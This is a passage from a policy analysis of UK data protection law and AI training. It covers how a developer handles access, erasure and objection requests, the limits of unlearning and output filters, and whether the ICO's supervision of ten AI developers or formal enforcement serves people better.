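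The same search can cover the data Larkmoor is preparing for its next training run. The existing weights are much harder to search, because nobody can open the file and read what it contains about her. Larkmoor could give the model the beginning of her post and see whether it completes the rest. This takes minutes, but if the model fails, a different prompt might still produce the text.

Larkmoor could also ask the chatbot about her, although the answers will vary and some may be invented. It can search any stored conversations in which users have mentioned her, as it would any other records.

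Larkmoor has promised to delete its scraped pages after two years. This is good practice, but from May 2028 Larkmoor will no longer be able to look up what it trained its model on, even if the model is still in use. Keeping a list of page addresses would partly solve this.

Developers will probably have to answer more of these requests. The ICO observes in guidance published in November 2026 that people increasingly use AI to help them make access requests. A developer that searches by hand would struggle if thousands of people asked a chatbot to write to every AI company.

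### Rectification

People can have inaccurate data about them corrected. The woman's old forum post says she works at a particular primary school, and she may have left years ago. The post is still an accurate record of where she worked in 2011, so Larkmoor would have little reason to rewrite its copy. It could attach a note or delete the page, and leave it out of the next training run.

Removing a page from the training data may not correct the model's answers, because the error may not come from any page. In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer mixed this invention with correct details, including his home town. If OpenAI had searched its training data, it might have found no false sentence to correct.

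Researchers can edit a model's weights to correct one fact, but the edit can fail to carry over to related questions or can disturb other facts. Most practical remedies therefore act on the output. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after OpenAI connected it to web search. The privacy group noyb, which complained to the Norwegian regulator on his behalf in March 2025, argued that the false information might remain inside the system. An earlier noyb complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could not block it without blocking other information about the person.

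Larkmoor's easiest solution is to stop its model answering questions about private individuals, which the company has already said is not an intended use. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could not do this as easily, because many of its users want to ask about people.

### Erasure

The woman can ask for erasure on several grounds, including that Larkmoor no longer needs the data or never had the right to use it. The second ground is strong here because the post concerns her health, and Larkmoor would struggle to find an Article 9 condition for using it.

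Larkmoor has to delete the page from the raw dataset, backups and the hosting company's servers. It should also look for copies, because someone on the gardening forum may have quoted her. The ICO's general guidance on AI says a company is unlikely to be justified in refusing to erase one person's data from a training set, because the remaining data will nearly always be enough for training.

If the post is still online, Larkmoor's next scrape will collect it again. The company therefore needs a list of pages to skip, which means keeping a small amount of information about someone who asked for their data to be erased. It can reduce this to a web address or a digital fingerprint of the text.

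The ICO also says in its guidance that a company that erases training data does not have to erase the model too, unless the model contains that data or somebody could infer the data from it. If Larkmoor finds that the model can complete the woman's post, it can no longer say that it has erased her data. The ICO recognises that a company in this position might have to retrain or delete the model, and suggests that retraining should not be prohibitively costly if the company is well organised. This was reasonable advice for a bank with a small loan-scoring model when the ICO first published it in 2020, but Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million.

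Deleting the page doesn't change the chatbot's output either. Larkmoor would have to block answers about the woman separately, even if their real source were a live web search. In that case, the forum's owner could help her more than Larkmoor.

### Objection

Before 1 September, the woman could have objected without giving a reason, and Larkmoor would only have had to add one line to its list of exclusions. She is now relying on the ordinary legal right to object, which applies because Larkmoor's lawful basis is legitimate interests. She must give grounds relating to her own situation. Larkmoor must then stop using her data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests. This test is harder for Larkmoor to meet than the balancing test in its legitimate interests assessment, because it has to consider her in particular.

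Larkmoor would probably lose the argument over the raw dataset and the next training run, because leaving out one page takes almost no effort. While Larkmoor considers the objection, she can also ask it to restrict its use of the page.

Her objection is harder to apply to the existing model. If the weights contain her data, then on a literal reading of the law Larkmoor processes that data every time the model runs, so a successful objection could require it to switch the model off. Larkmoor would reply that dozens of retailers depend on the model and that the chance of a leak is tiny. A regulator might well accept this, particularly if Larkmoor also blocked the relevant output.

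That reply is uncomfortable because a developer that makes somebody's data harder to remove gains more compelling grounds for keeping it. Data protection by design should prevent a developer from benefiting in this way. Larkmoor's difficulties would deserve much less sympathy if it had neither opened a period for objections nor kept an index of its pages.

### Four ways to keep data out of a model's answers

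Suppose that one training run costs Larkmoor £20 million, and that it receives 2,000 valid erasure requests a year. It has four main options.

| Method | What happens to the post | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal before training | It never reaches the weights | Very low | Does nothing for models already trained |
| Retraining | The new weights do not contain it | £20 million a run | The old model stays in use until Larkmoor withdraws it |
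| Machine unlearning | The model becomes less likely to reproduce it | Moderate | The text may come back |
| Output filter | It stays in the weights, but the chatbot withholds it | Low, but continuing | Reworded answers can get through |

Removing data before training is the most reliable option, and recent experiments support it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were trained after text about dangerous biology had been filtered out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The filtered models resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, far more than models the researchers had tried to make safe after training. A person's data is harder to filter than a subject, because it may be in one sentence on an unexpected page.

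Removing some people's details from the training data can also cause a model to memorise other people's, as Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025). Larkmoor should therefore repeat its extraction test after a large batch of removals instead of assuming the risk has fallen.

Retraining for each request would cost Larkmoor £40 billion a year. Retraining once a year for all 2,000 people would cost £10,000 per person. If Larkmoor was going to train a new model every year anyway, the extra cost would be close to zero, and people would wait six months on average.

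Copies of the model saved partway through training help little when many posts have to be removed. If the woman's post were the only one, Larkmoor could restart from a copy saved just before the model reached it, and on average avoid repeating half the run. With 2,000 posts scattered at random, the first would typically come up within the first 0.1% of the run, so Larkmoor would have to repeat almost all of it.

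Leading developers now release new models every few months, but a new version may be the old pre-trained model with different fine-tuning. Its weights then still carry whatever pre-training left in them. A promise to leave somebody out of "future models" is therefore much more useful if the developer says when it will next pre-train a model from scratch and when it will withdraw the current one.

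Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this wait. The developer trains the model a little further, so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text but keeps its other abilities. It is hard to tell whether this removes the information or only stops the model from producing it.

Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested unlearning on models with 7 billion parameters. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding cancelled many of the changes. A developer could therefore undo much of its own unlearning by compressing the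 model this way.

A little extra training can have the same effect. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), found that 16 training steps or fewer were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. They tested knowledge of dangerous subjects, which is spread across many documents, so the result might differ for a single forum post. Outsiders also cannot retrain a model that the developer keeps on its own servers. A developer that relies on unlearning should still test the exact version it offers to customers, and again after every update.

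Output filters take effect faster than the other methods. Within hours of the woman's request, Larkmoor could block any answer that combined her first name, her school and epilepsy. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues tested a simple filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still produced memorised passages with small changes.

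A broader filter that blocks a person's name can protect them from false or private information, but it can also stop the model from mentioning anyone else with that name. Those people never asked for the filter. In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it would not write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

Filters also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators that includes the ICO, distinguishes openly released models from closed ones, whose developers may be able to rely more on technical controls. If Larkmoor had released its weights in September, no method it chose in response to the woman's November request would have changed the copies already downloaded.

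Developers can also limit memorisation for everybody in advance. Differential privacy is a training method that caps the influence of each passage and adds random noise. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained entirely this way. Google's tests detected no memorisation. The setting it used guarantees that including a given passage makes any training result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a minute chance of failure. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models of a similar size from five years earlier. The guarantee also applies to each passage of 1,024 text fragments separately, so it protects somebody mentioned once much better than somebody mentioned on a hundred pages.

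For a request that arrives after training, Larkmoor's best available answer is probably to delete the page, block the output straight away, keep the page out of the next pre-training run and set a date for withdrawing the current model. The woman's data might still be in the weights until then, and Larkmoor should tell her so.

### What the ICO expects and what it concedes

The ICO made its most demanding statement on this subject in 2024. According to Osborne Clarke, it said developers should design systems that let them identify a specific person's data at every stage, including in the training set and the model itself. Larkmoor can do this for its training set with a good index. No developer can do it fully for the weights of a large language model, and the extraction test is only a partial substitute.

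The changes that the ICO announced in October 2026 included "stronger mechanisms" for people to exercise their rights, which shows that it still found developers' arrangements inadequate. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told DIGIT that the commitments would help people "better understand and control how their data is used". Neither DIGIT nor Privacy Laws & Business describes a particular mechanism, and the latter's two examples, from Anthropic and Apple, are about explaining and documenting the processing. It is therefore unclear whether the ICO was mainly concerned about forms that people could not find, requests that nobody answered, or data that stayed in the model after a developer had agreed to erase it, which is much harder to fix than the other two.

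A developer needs no new technology to meet part of the ICO's expectation that people be able to exercise their rights. It can accept requests from people who have no account, search its training data properly, and explain what it has and has not removed. An objection form that affects only the next model may be acceptable, but only if the form states this limit.

The ICO conceded that current training practices make compliance technically difficult, but the passage that Privacy Laws & Business quotes does not specify which duties it meant. Erasure from existing weights is the most obvious candidate. VaultGemma suggests that the ICO's hope for better privacy technology is reasonable, though the gap in quality was still large in 2025.

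The UK GDPR lets a company consider the available technology and its cost when designing safeguards, but the right to erasure has no general exception for data that is expensive to remove. Until Parliament changes that, a developer whose model can still reproduce the woman's post after she has made a valid request to erase it is probably breaking the law, even if it has done everything currently practical.

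## What each developer promised, and how to check it

Privacy Laws & Business describes changes at two of the ten developers, Anthropic and Apple, and lists the other eight only by name. DIGIT, Poireault and Stan describe general kinds of change without linking them to specific companies.

It is also unclear how much the eight have done. Privacy Laws & Business wrote on 13 October that they "have made changes", but the ICO's wording, which is safer to rely on, also covered promises. Neither Privacy Laws & Business nor Poireault mentions a deadline for any company.

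The last column below suggests where a change would probably appear, judging by what each company already publishes.

| Company | Reported change | Made or promised | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy notice |
| Anthropic | Explains its separate purposes for using personal data across model development | Made | Privacy policy for non-users |
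| Apple | Will add training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and LIA | Promised | Privacy documents (the LIA is not public) |
| Cohere | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy |
| DeepSeek | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy |
| Google | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy and its archive of earlier versions |
| Meta | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy and objection forms |
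| Microsoft | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy statement and its change history |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy and request portal |
| Stability AI | Not specified | Unclear | Privacy policy |

Google and Microsoft are the easiest to follow because they keep public records of past changes. For the others, a reader may need an old copy from the Internet Archive. But old copies are of limited use when the company's promises aren't public. Someone who spots a new sentence in Cohere's policy cannot tell whether the ICO asked for it. If the policy has not changed, Cohere may have broken a promise or promised something else.

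### Anthropic and Apple, before and after

Anthropic publishes several documents about personal data, so it is easy to compare the wrong ones. For example, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of Anthropic's consumer plans would be able to choose whether the company could train on their chats, and that it would keep the chats for five years if they agreed. That announcement came more than a year before the ICO's and concerned account holders, whereas the change in the table is for people without accounts.

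Anthropic's *Model training notice* is a better starting point. On 29 June 2026, it listed several sources of training data, including public web pages, datasets from other organisations, and conversations that users had submitted as feedback or agreed to share. According to the notice, Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, does not open password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt. The woman in Leeds could have worked out that ClaudeBot might have copied her post from an open forum but not from a members-only one. She could not have ruled out the members-only forum as a source, because Anthropic also listed non-public datasets obtained from businesses.

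Anthropic has already separated its purposes for processing personal data by stage, Privacy Laws & Business reported in October. How much this helps readers depends on the wording, which Privacy Laws & Business does not quote. If Anthropic repeats "to develop and improve our models" under each stage, the new headings tell readers nothing more about why it uses the data.

The starting point for Apple is its general privacy policy, updated on 30 July 2025 and still online in June 2026 (Apple, 2025). Apple promises to treat any data relating to an identifiable individual as personal data, wherever that person lives. In much vaguer, long-standing wording about data from other sources, Apple says it may use datasets containing images, voices or other data about identifiable people for research and development. Few readers would guess from this that Apple trains language models on web pages.

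Apple had already disclosed more in a 2024 research article, *Introducing Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models*. Apple said it trains its models on licensed data and public web pages collected by its crawler, does not use customers' private data, and filters out details such as social security and credit card numbers.

Apple could therefore meet the literal terms of its promise to describe its exclusion filters by copying that sentence into its privacy policy, without changing how it trains anything. The woman would be no better informed, because her post contains neither kind of number. To meet the promise's purpose, Apple would have to tell her whether the filters look for health information, which kinds of site the crawler skips and how much sensitive material gets through in tests. As of 13 October, Apple had not published the update.

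Poireault and Privacy Laws & Business both quote the ICO but none of the ten companies. A company that has said nothing since 8 October may still have changed its privacy policy, because firms often do so without a press release. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement carries a modification date of 14 October 2026, six days after the ICO named the company. That date may not reflect a change in substance, since repairing a link can also update it.

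Automated comparisons have a similar problem. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared versions of Anthropic's main privacy policy line by line. The comparison marks a sentence about cookies as removed, though nearly the same sentence appears elsewhere in it, so somebody still has to read both versions.

### What outsiders can confirm

Privacy Laws & Business describes changes to three sets of documents. An outsider can check Anthropic's policy and Apple's privacy documents on public pages, but only the ICO can check Apple's LIA. Reading a public page confirms only that the words are there. Finding out whether they are true usually takes access to the company's data, as the table below shows. The table's last two rows cover kinds of change that the ICO announced but that press reports don't link to any company.

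| Change | What an outsider can confirm | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic explains its separate purposes | The policy gives a purpose for each stage | Anthropic uses the data only for those purposes |
| Apple describes its measures and filters | The description is there | The filters work |
| Apple updates its LIA | Nothing | The new text and the evidence for it |
| Stronger ways to exercise rights | A form exists and people get replies | The data has gone from the training set |
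| Tougher assessment of safeguards | Nothing, unless the company publishes results | The tests and their results |

Outsiders can test the rights mechanisms without anyone's permission. Suppose 20 volunteers who have no accounts with the ten developers each write to all of them, include a link to a page that names the volunteer, and ask for a copy of their data. If a company ignores one request in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of its 20 will go unanswered. If it ignores one in fifty, the chance is only 33%. If a company answered all 20, widespread neglect would therefore be unlikely, but the test could easily miss occasional failures. The volunteers could repeat it six months later to see whether the replies had improved.

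Exclusion filters are much harder to test from outside. A campaigner could post an invented sentence on a health forum that a developer claims to exclude, then test the developer's next model for traces of it. Meeus, Shilov, Faysse and colleagues tried something similar for copyright in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), planting made-up sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Existing methods could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times, and detected longer ones only imperfectly when they were repeated 1,000 times. Finding no trace of a sentence that appeared once is therefore almost no evidence that the filter worked.

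Website owners can check some claims about crawling that ordinary readers can't. In July 2024 the repair-guide site iFixit found in its server logs that ClaudeBot had visited about a million times in a day. Its chief executive said the visits stopped after iFixit excluded the crawler in its robots.txt file. The epilepsy forum's owner could make the same check, but couldn't tell from the logs whether a developer had obtained the pages from someone else's dataset.

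Researchers could also apply the coding scheme of King and colleagues to British privacy policies from before and after October 2026, to see whether the published terms on users' chats had improved. They would learn much less about scraped data this way, since it was not the subject of the study.

EU law gives outsiders a more uniform document to check, the training-data summary required by the AI Act. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that 20 models appeared to lack one. The lab graded most of the summaries it had evaluated C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It could count missing summaries because the Act specifies which developers must provide one and from what date. Nobody can make an equivalent count of the British promises without a list of what each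 company agreed to do and when.

The woman in Leeds could ask Apple for its LIA, but her right of access covers her own personal data, not a company's legal reasoning. The EDPB encourages companies to tell people about the balancing test on request, but its guidance does not bind Apple in Britain. A freedom of information request to the ICO would probably fail too, because under the Data Protection Act 2018 the regulator's staff commit an offence if they disclose confidential information about an identifiable business without lawful authority, such as the company's consent or an overriding public interest.

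### How the ICO will monitor the promises

Poireault and Privacy Laws & Business report no timetable for the ICO's monitoring, no list of checks and no plan to publish the results.

They do not report a set penalty for breaking a promise either. The ICO has threatened to intervene over avoidable harm or inadequate safeguards, but Apple could break its promise by leaving its LIA unchanged and still have adequate safeguards. The ICO would then have to decide whether the old LIA itself broke the law.

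To check a commitment, the ICO can order the company to hand over information and can inspect its processing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. Such a report would work well for Apple's filters, because the expert could run them on a sample of pages and count what they missed.

The ICO may well check without waiting for complaints. *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that foundation model development is more likely to attract proactive scrutiny because it is a priority area in the ICO's AI strategy.

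The ICO has published more measurable results before. In November 2024, after auditing suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it reported that it had made almost 300 recommendations and that the companies, which it did not name, had accepted all of them at least in part. In October 2026 it named the ten developers, but the press reports don't include a count of what it had asked for or what they had agreed to. The ICO could provide both names and measurable results with very little work by publishing a table of the ten companies, their promises, the due dates and the progress so far, which would also make it embarrassing for a company to miss a date.

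### Whether the promises bind in law

The promises are almost certainly not legally binding. A promise does not become a court order when a regulator accepts it, and UK data protection law has no special procedure for making such promises enforceable.

Under UK competition law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can accept commitments from companies and ask a court to enforce them. In February 2022, it accepted commitments from Google about the company's plan to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. An independent trustee monitored Google's compliance, and the CMA published regular progress reports until it released Google from the commitments in October 2025.

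The ICO used to ask companies for signed undertakings, and Google broke one of its own. Google's Street View cars had collected fragments of people's emails and other private data from unsecured wifi networks. In November 2010 Google signed an undertaking to delete the British data and accept an audit of its privacy practices. The audit took place in 2011, but in July 2012 Google told the ICO it had found that it still had some of the data.

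The undertaking had no legal force of its own, so the ICO had to use its statutory powers. In June 2013, more than two and a half years after the promise, it served an enforcement notice that gave Google 35 days to delete the remaining data. The ICO had learned of the breach from Google itself and might not have discovered it otherwise.

The ICO would have to do much the same today. If Apple broke its promise, the ICO could order it to comply only by showing that it had breached a duty under the UK GDPR. The older undertakings were at least published, and some set deadlines. Google signed another in January 2015, agreeing to make its privacy policy clearer, with the first changes due by 30 June that year.

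An unenforceable promise can still have some legal effect. A company that promised to fix a gap cannot easily claim later that it did not know about it, which matters because the ICO must consider whether a breach was deliberate or negligent when it decides on a fine. Breaking a published promise can itself breach the company's duty of transparency. For example, if Apple said in its privacy policy that it excluded health forums but scraped them anyway, it would be giving people false information.

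The woman in Leeds cannot sue Apple for breaking a promise it made to the ICO. She can complain to the ICO or ask a court to enforce her rights under the UK GDPR, but she would have to show a breach of the law in her own case. Business customers have more leverage because they can put promises into contracts. Arnold & Porter note that buyers increasingly expect specific terms on AI, including rights over training data. A council buying a chatbot could require the supplier to complete the changes it had promised the ICO by a fixed date, and reserve the right to cancel if it did not.

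The ICO could also write the same expectations into the statutory code of practice on AI that it must now produce. The courts and the ICO would have to take the code into account where relevant, though breaking it would not be unlawful in itself. The code would also apply to developers outside the programme, such as Mistral, whenever UK law covers what they do.

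## Supervision or enforcement: the case for each

Instead of negotiating changes, the ICO could have used its formal powers under the Data Protection Act 2018. Against a company like Larkmoor, it would normally start with an information notice, a written demand for particular facts or documents. If Larkmoor ignored the notice, the ICO could fine it or ask a court to order it to answer. Knowingly making a false statement in reply is a crime. An assessment notice lets ICO staff enter a company's offices, inspect its equipment and watch it process data. The ICO can issue either notice without first establishing a breach, so both are compatible with supervision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets it make employees attend an interview if it suspects a breach.

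The ICO can issue an enforcement notice only if it is satisfied that a company has failed in a legal duty. The notice orders the company to do something or to stop doing something. The ICO could order Larkmoor to publish an adequate privacy notice, to delete the post from the gardening forum or, in a serious case, to stop using its model. A company usually gets time to appeal before it has to comply, but in an urgent case the ICO can give it as little as 24 hours.

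The ICO can also fine a company, after notifying it of the proposed fine and considering its response. For breaches of the rules on lawful basis, special category data, transparency or individual rights, the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For failures of data protection by design, it is £8.7 million or 2%, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so 4% would be about $16 billion. The ICO's largest fine to date was £20 million, on British Airways in 2020.

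A company can challenge any of these notices before a tribunal, which can look at the facts afresh.

### The Grok investigation

The ICO did formally investigate xAI, the eleventh company in its programme. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could use xAI's Grok chatbot to turn photographs of real women into pictures of them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The ICO asked X and xAI for information on 7 January and opened formal investigations on 3 February.

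Poireault notes that the ICO opened two investigations, one into X.AI LLC, which develops Grok, and one into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in Europe. When it opened them, the ICO said it would examine whether the companies had used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. Stan reported that the investigations were still under way on 8 October, eight months later. The ICO had not announced any finding or penalty by then.

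X restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people in mid-January, before the ICO's investigations began. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, was already investigating, and the prime minister had condemned the images. The ICO's investigations therefore can't have caused that change, although its early questions may have added to the pressure.

Victims, journalists and politicians could all see the harm from Grok, whereas the woman in Leeds cannot see what a developer has done with her post. This probably explains much of the difference in treatment, and it makes xAI a poor test of whether enforcement would have worked better on the ten developers. The ICO was also investigating xAI over a different problem, the images Grok produced, while its work with the ten was mostly about how they trained their models.

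### A quiet reception

The October announcement caused much less of a stir than the Grok images had. The trade press covered it mostly in the ICO's own terms. Neither Poireault nor Privacy Laws & Business includes a response from a privacy group, a politician or any of the ten companies.

Lawyers paid more attention to the ICO's expectations than to the developers' commitments. Jameson, for example, wrote that the ICO was "hailing" a number of commitments, then compared its positions with the EDPB's. It is unclear whether campaigners were silent because they were satisfied or because they had seen too little detail to object to. Most of the arguments below therefore come from earlier disputes about how the ICO works, or from regulators themselves.

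### The case for supervision

John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, told *The Times* in November 2024 that he doubted large fines were the best way to influence technology companies. He said they could tie up his office in litigation for years.

The ICO's case against Clearview AI supports him. Clearview, an American company, scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web, including British people's, and sold a search tool to police forces. In May 2022 the ICO fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023 because it found that UK data protection law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign law enforcement. Two years later a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the ICO was still arguing about whether it had jurisdiction.

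Regulators also say supervision gives them a better view of what companies are doing. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes its supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and says this lets it influence a product's design before any processing starts. The ICO could obtain many of the same documents with an information notice, but it would have to know what to ask for.

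Legal uncertainty is another reason for caution. If Jameson is right that no Article 9 condition neatly fits model development, the ICO could accuse every large developer of the same breach. It would then face several of the world's richest companies in court over a question it has struggled to answer itself. If it lost, the ruling would bind it in later cases, which could leave people with less protection than they have under the present uncertainty.

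The ICO's admission about technical difficulty supports a similar argument. In its December 2024 account of the technology, the ICO said the design of generative models could make it "challenging for organisations to demonstrate compliance". By October 2026 it acknowledged challenges with compliance itself, according to the passage quoted by Privacy Laws & Business. A fine would not give Larkmoor a way to remove one post from its model's weights. Larkmoor could pay and carry on, or withdraw the model, and the ICO may reasonably have thought both outcomes worse than gradually improving safeguards.

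### What the ICO wants from the government

The ICO says it is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government and that industry, regulators and ministers will have to work together on them. The passage does not specify what the ICO wants ministers to do. They could create an exception for data that developers cannot remove from a model, which would reduce the woman's rights, or add an Article 9 condition with strict safeguards. They could also leave the law alone and fund research on better ways to remove data, which might eventually let her exercise those rights.

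The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already asked for evidence on data regulation and AI, and the campaign group Privacy International replied two weeks before the ICO's announcement. *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* sets out where the group thinks the data protection framework works and where it needs improvement.

Developers can now quote the ICO's appeal to government when they lobby for a weaker law. They can also quote it before a tribunal if the ICO later tries to fine them for something it has called technically difficult. The ICO was probably still right to be open about the difficulty. Developers had made the same point in the 2024 consultation, and the ICO would have found it harder to ask for a solution if it had denied the problem.

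### The case against supervision

In November 2025, more than 70 campaign groups, lawyers and academics wrote to a parliamentary committee asking it to investigate what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. They wrote after the ICO decided not to open a formal investigation into the Ministry of Defence over a leak of personal details of Afghans who had applied to come to Britain. Their main complaint, that the ICO leaves serious failures without formal consequences, also applies to AI developers, though the letter was not about them.

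The ICO has published no finding that any of the ten developers broke the law. The woman in Leeds could cite such a finding if she sued for compensation, and a small developer could learn from it which practices are unlawful. Neither can tell from Apple's promise to add detail to its legitimate interests assessment whether the old version was legally inadequate or merely short. The promise also gives outsiders little to check.

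If a developer that neglects a duty faces no penalty, only a request to start complying, its cheapest course is to wait for the request. A competitor that paid for licensed data and published proper notices from the start gets no reward for doing so. Bad publicity could discourage waiting, but the October announcement presented the ten companies as having improved.

Any breach in past training is harder to remedy. Ireland's regulator has told companies that no amount of transparency after processing excuses a failure to inform people beforehand (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). On that principle, a developer that trained a model without proper notice cannot repair the breach by publishing a notice in 2026. The British coverage does not mention any of the ten deleting a model or a training set.

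Regulators elsewhere have ordered companies to delete their models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. Everalbum was a small company, and few people relied on its product. An order to delete one of the ten companies' leading models would disrupt millions of users, and a tribunal might well find it disproportionate, because most of the training data would be unrelated to the breach.

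Legal uncertainty and technical difficulty are much stronger arguments for Article 9 and erasure than for naming data sources or answering requests. In Almond's December 2024 blog post, the ICO told developers to be open about their use of people's information, and it was still announcing improvements in transparency 22 months later.

If a company was still not meeting these simpler duties, an enforcement notice without a fine would have been a reasonable next step. It would have set a deadline for the company and made the ICO's finding public. The ICO did something similar in October 2023, when it sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice saying the company might not have properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, especially to children. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

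### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's regulator tried both an urgent order and a fine. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service on 28 April, after it had published more information about training, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and started asking users to confirm their age.

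In December 2024 the regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had concluded that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and failed to inform people properly. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after the original order.

The urgent order led to quick changes, but the fine achieved very little. Formal cases against other companies show a similar difference between orders and fines, although four cases are too few to establish a general rule.

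| Case | Formal step | First change by the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Order to stop, March 2023; €15 million fine, December 2024 | Within a month of the order | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| X, Ireland | High Court application, August 2024 | Within days | X suspended its use of the posts |
| Snap, UK | Preliminary enforcement notice, October 2023 | Within seven months | ICO closed the case without a penalty |
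| Clearview AI, UK | £7.5 million fine and deletion order, May 2022 | None while the appeals continued | Higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025 |

Edwards's argument about litigation is therefore a good one against relying on fines but a weaker one against orders, because a company that wants to keep its product on the market often changes it before a court rules. Clearview had less reason to change its product because it had no British customers by then.

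### Ireland's combination of the two

Ireland is the closest comparison, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there and its Data Protection Commission leads their supervision for the EU. The Data Protection Commission (2026) said when announcing its September report that it had dealt with companies over roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It named 11 of the companies, including six of the ICO's ten: Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

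Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The Commission says they produced "significant improvements" in lawful basis, transparency, the amount of data companies use and the protection of children. This is a regulator's assessment of its own work, like the ICO's in October. According to Woollacott, 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency. In some of those cases, the company thought it had a good reason to say little, for example because fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked.

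Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for 25% of the Irish Data Protection Commission's engagement with companies, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total.

The Commission has also been more willing than the ICO to use its formal powers against large technology companies. Maples' *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* says the Commission had 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025 and 87 statutory inquiries in progress at the end of the year. The Commission issued ten final decisions that year. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* puts the Commission's fines at €530.77 million for the year and €4.04 billion since May 2018.

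Nearly all of the 2025 figure comes from a single €530 million fine on TikTok, which was for sending Europeans' data to China, not for training AI. TikTok has appealed, as has LinkedIn over an earlier fine of €310 million. Even so, the TikTok fine was more than twenty times the ICO's largest, and a company deciding whether to follow an Irish recommendation presumably takes that into account.

The most effective Irish step on AI training was a court application. In August 2024 the Commission asked the High Court to make X stop or restrict its use of people's data to train AI, including Grok. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, X agreed within a couple of days to suspend its use of EU and EEA users' public posts from 7 May to 1 August. By then X had been using the posts for nearly three months, and the agreement did not cover British users.

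McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* records that the Commission went on to open an inquiry into one of Google's AI models in September 2024. In April 2025 the Commission also opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, a question that the ICO's investigation does not obviously cover.

The latest Irish example is from 4 December 2026. After the Data Protection Commission objected, several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents and similar tools could read. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) says such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". It does not name the companies or set penalties, but it gives other companies a clear rule.

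The ICO could do the same without opening a formal case. It could say, for instance, that a privacy notice breaches Article 14 if it describes data sources only as "publicly available". The Irish example also suggests that supervision works best before a company starts training, whereas the ICO mostly dealt with finished models.

### Whether the ICO's own circumstances explain its choice

Supervision is convincing only if the regulator will act when a company refuses to cooperate. The case for it therefore depends partly on the condition of the ICO, which had a difficult year before the announcement.

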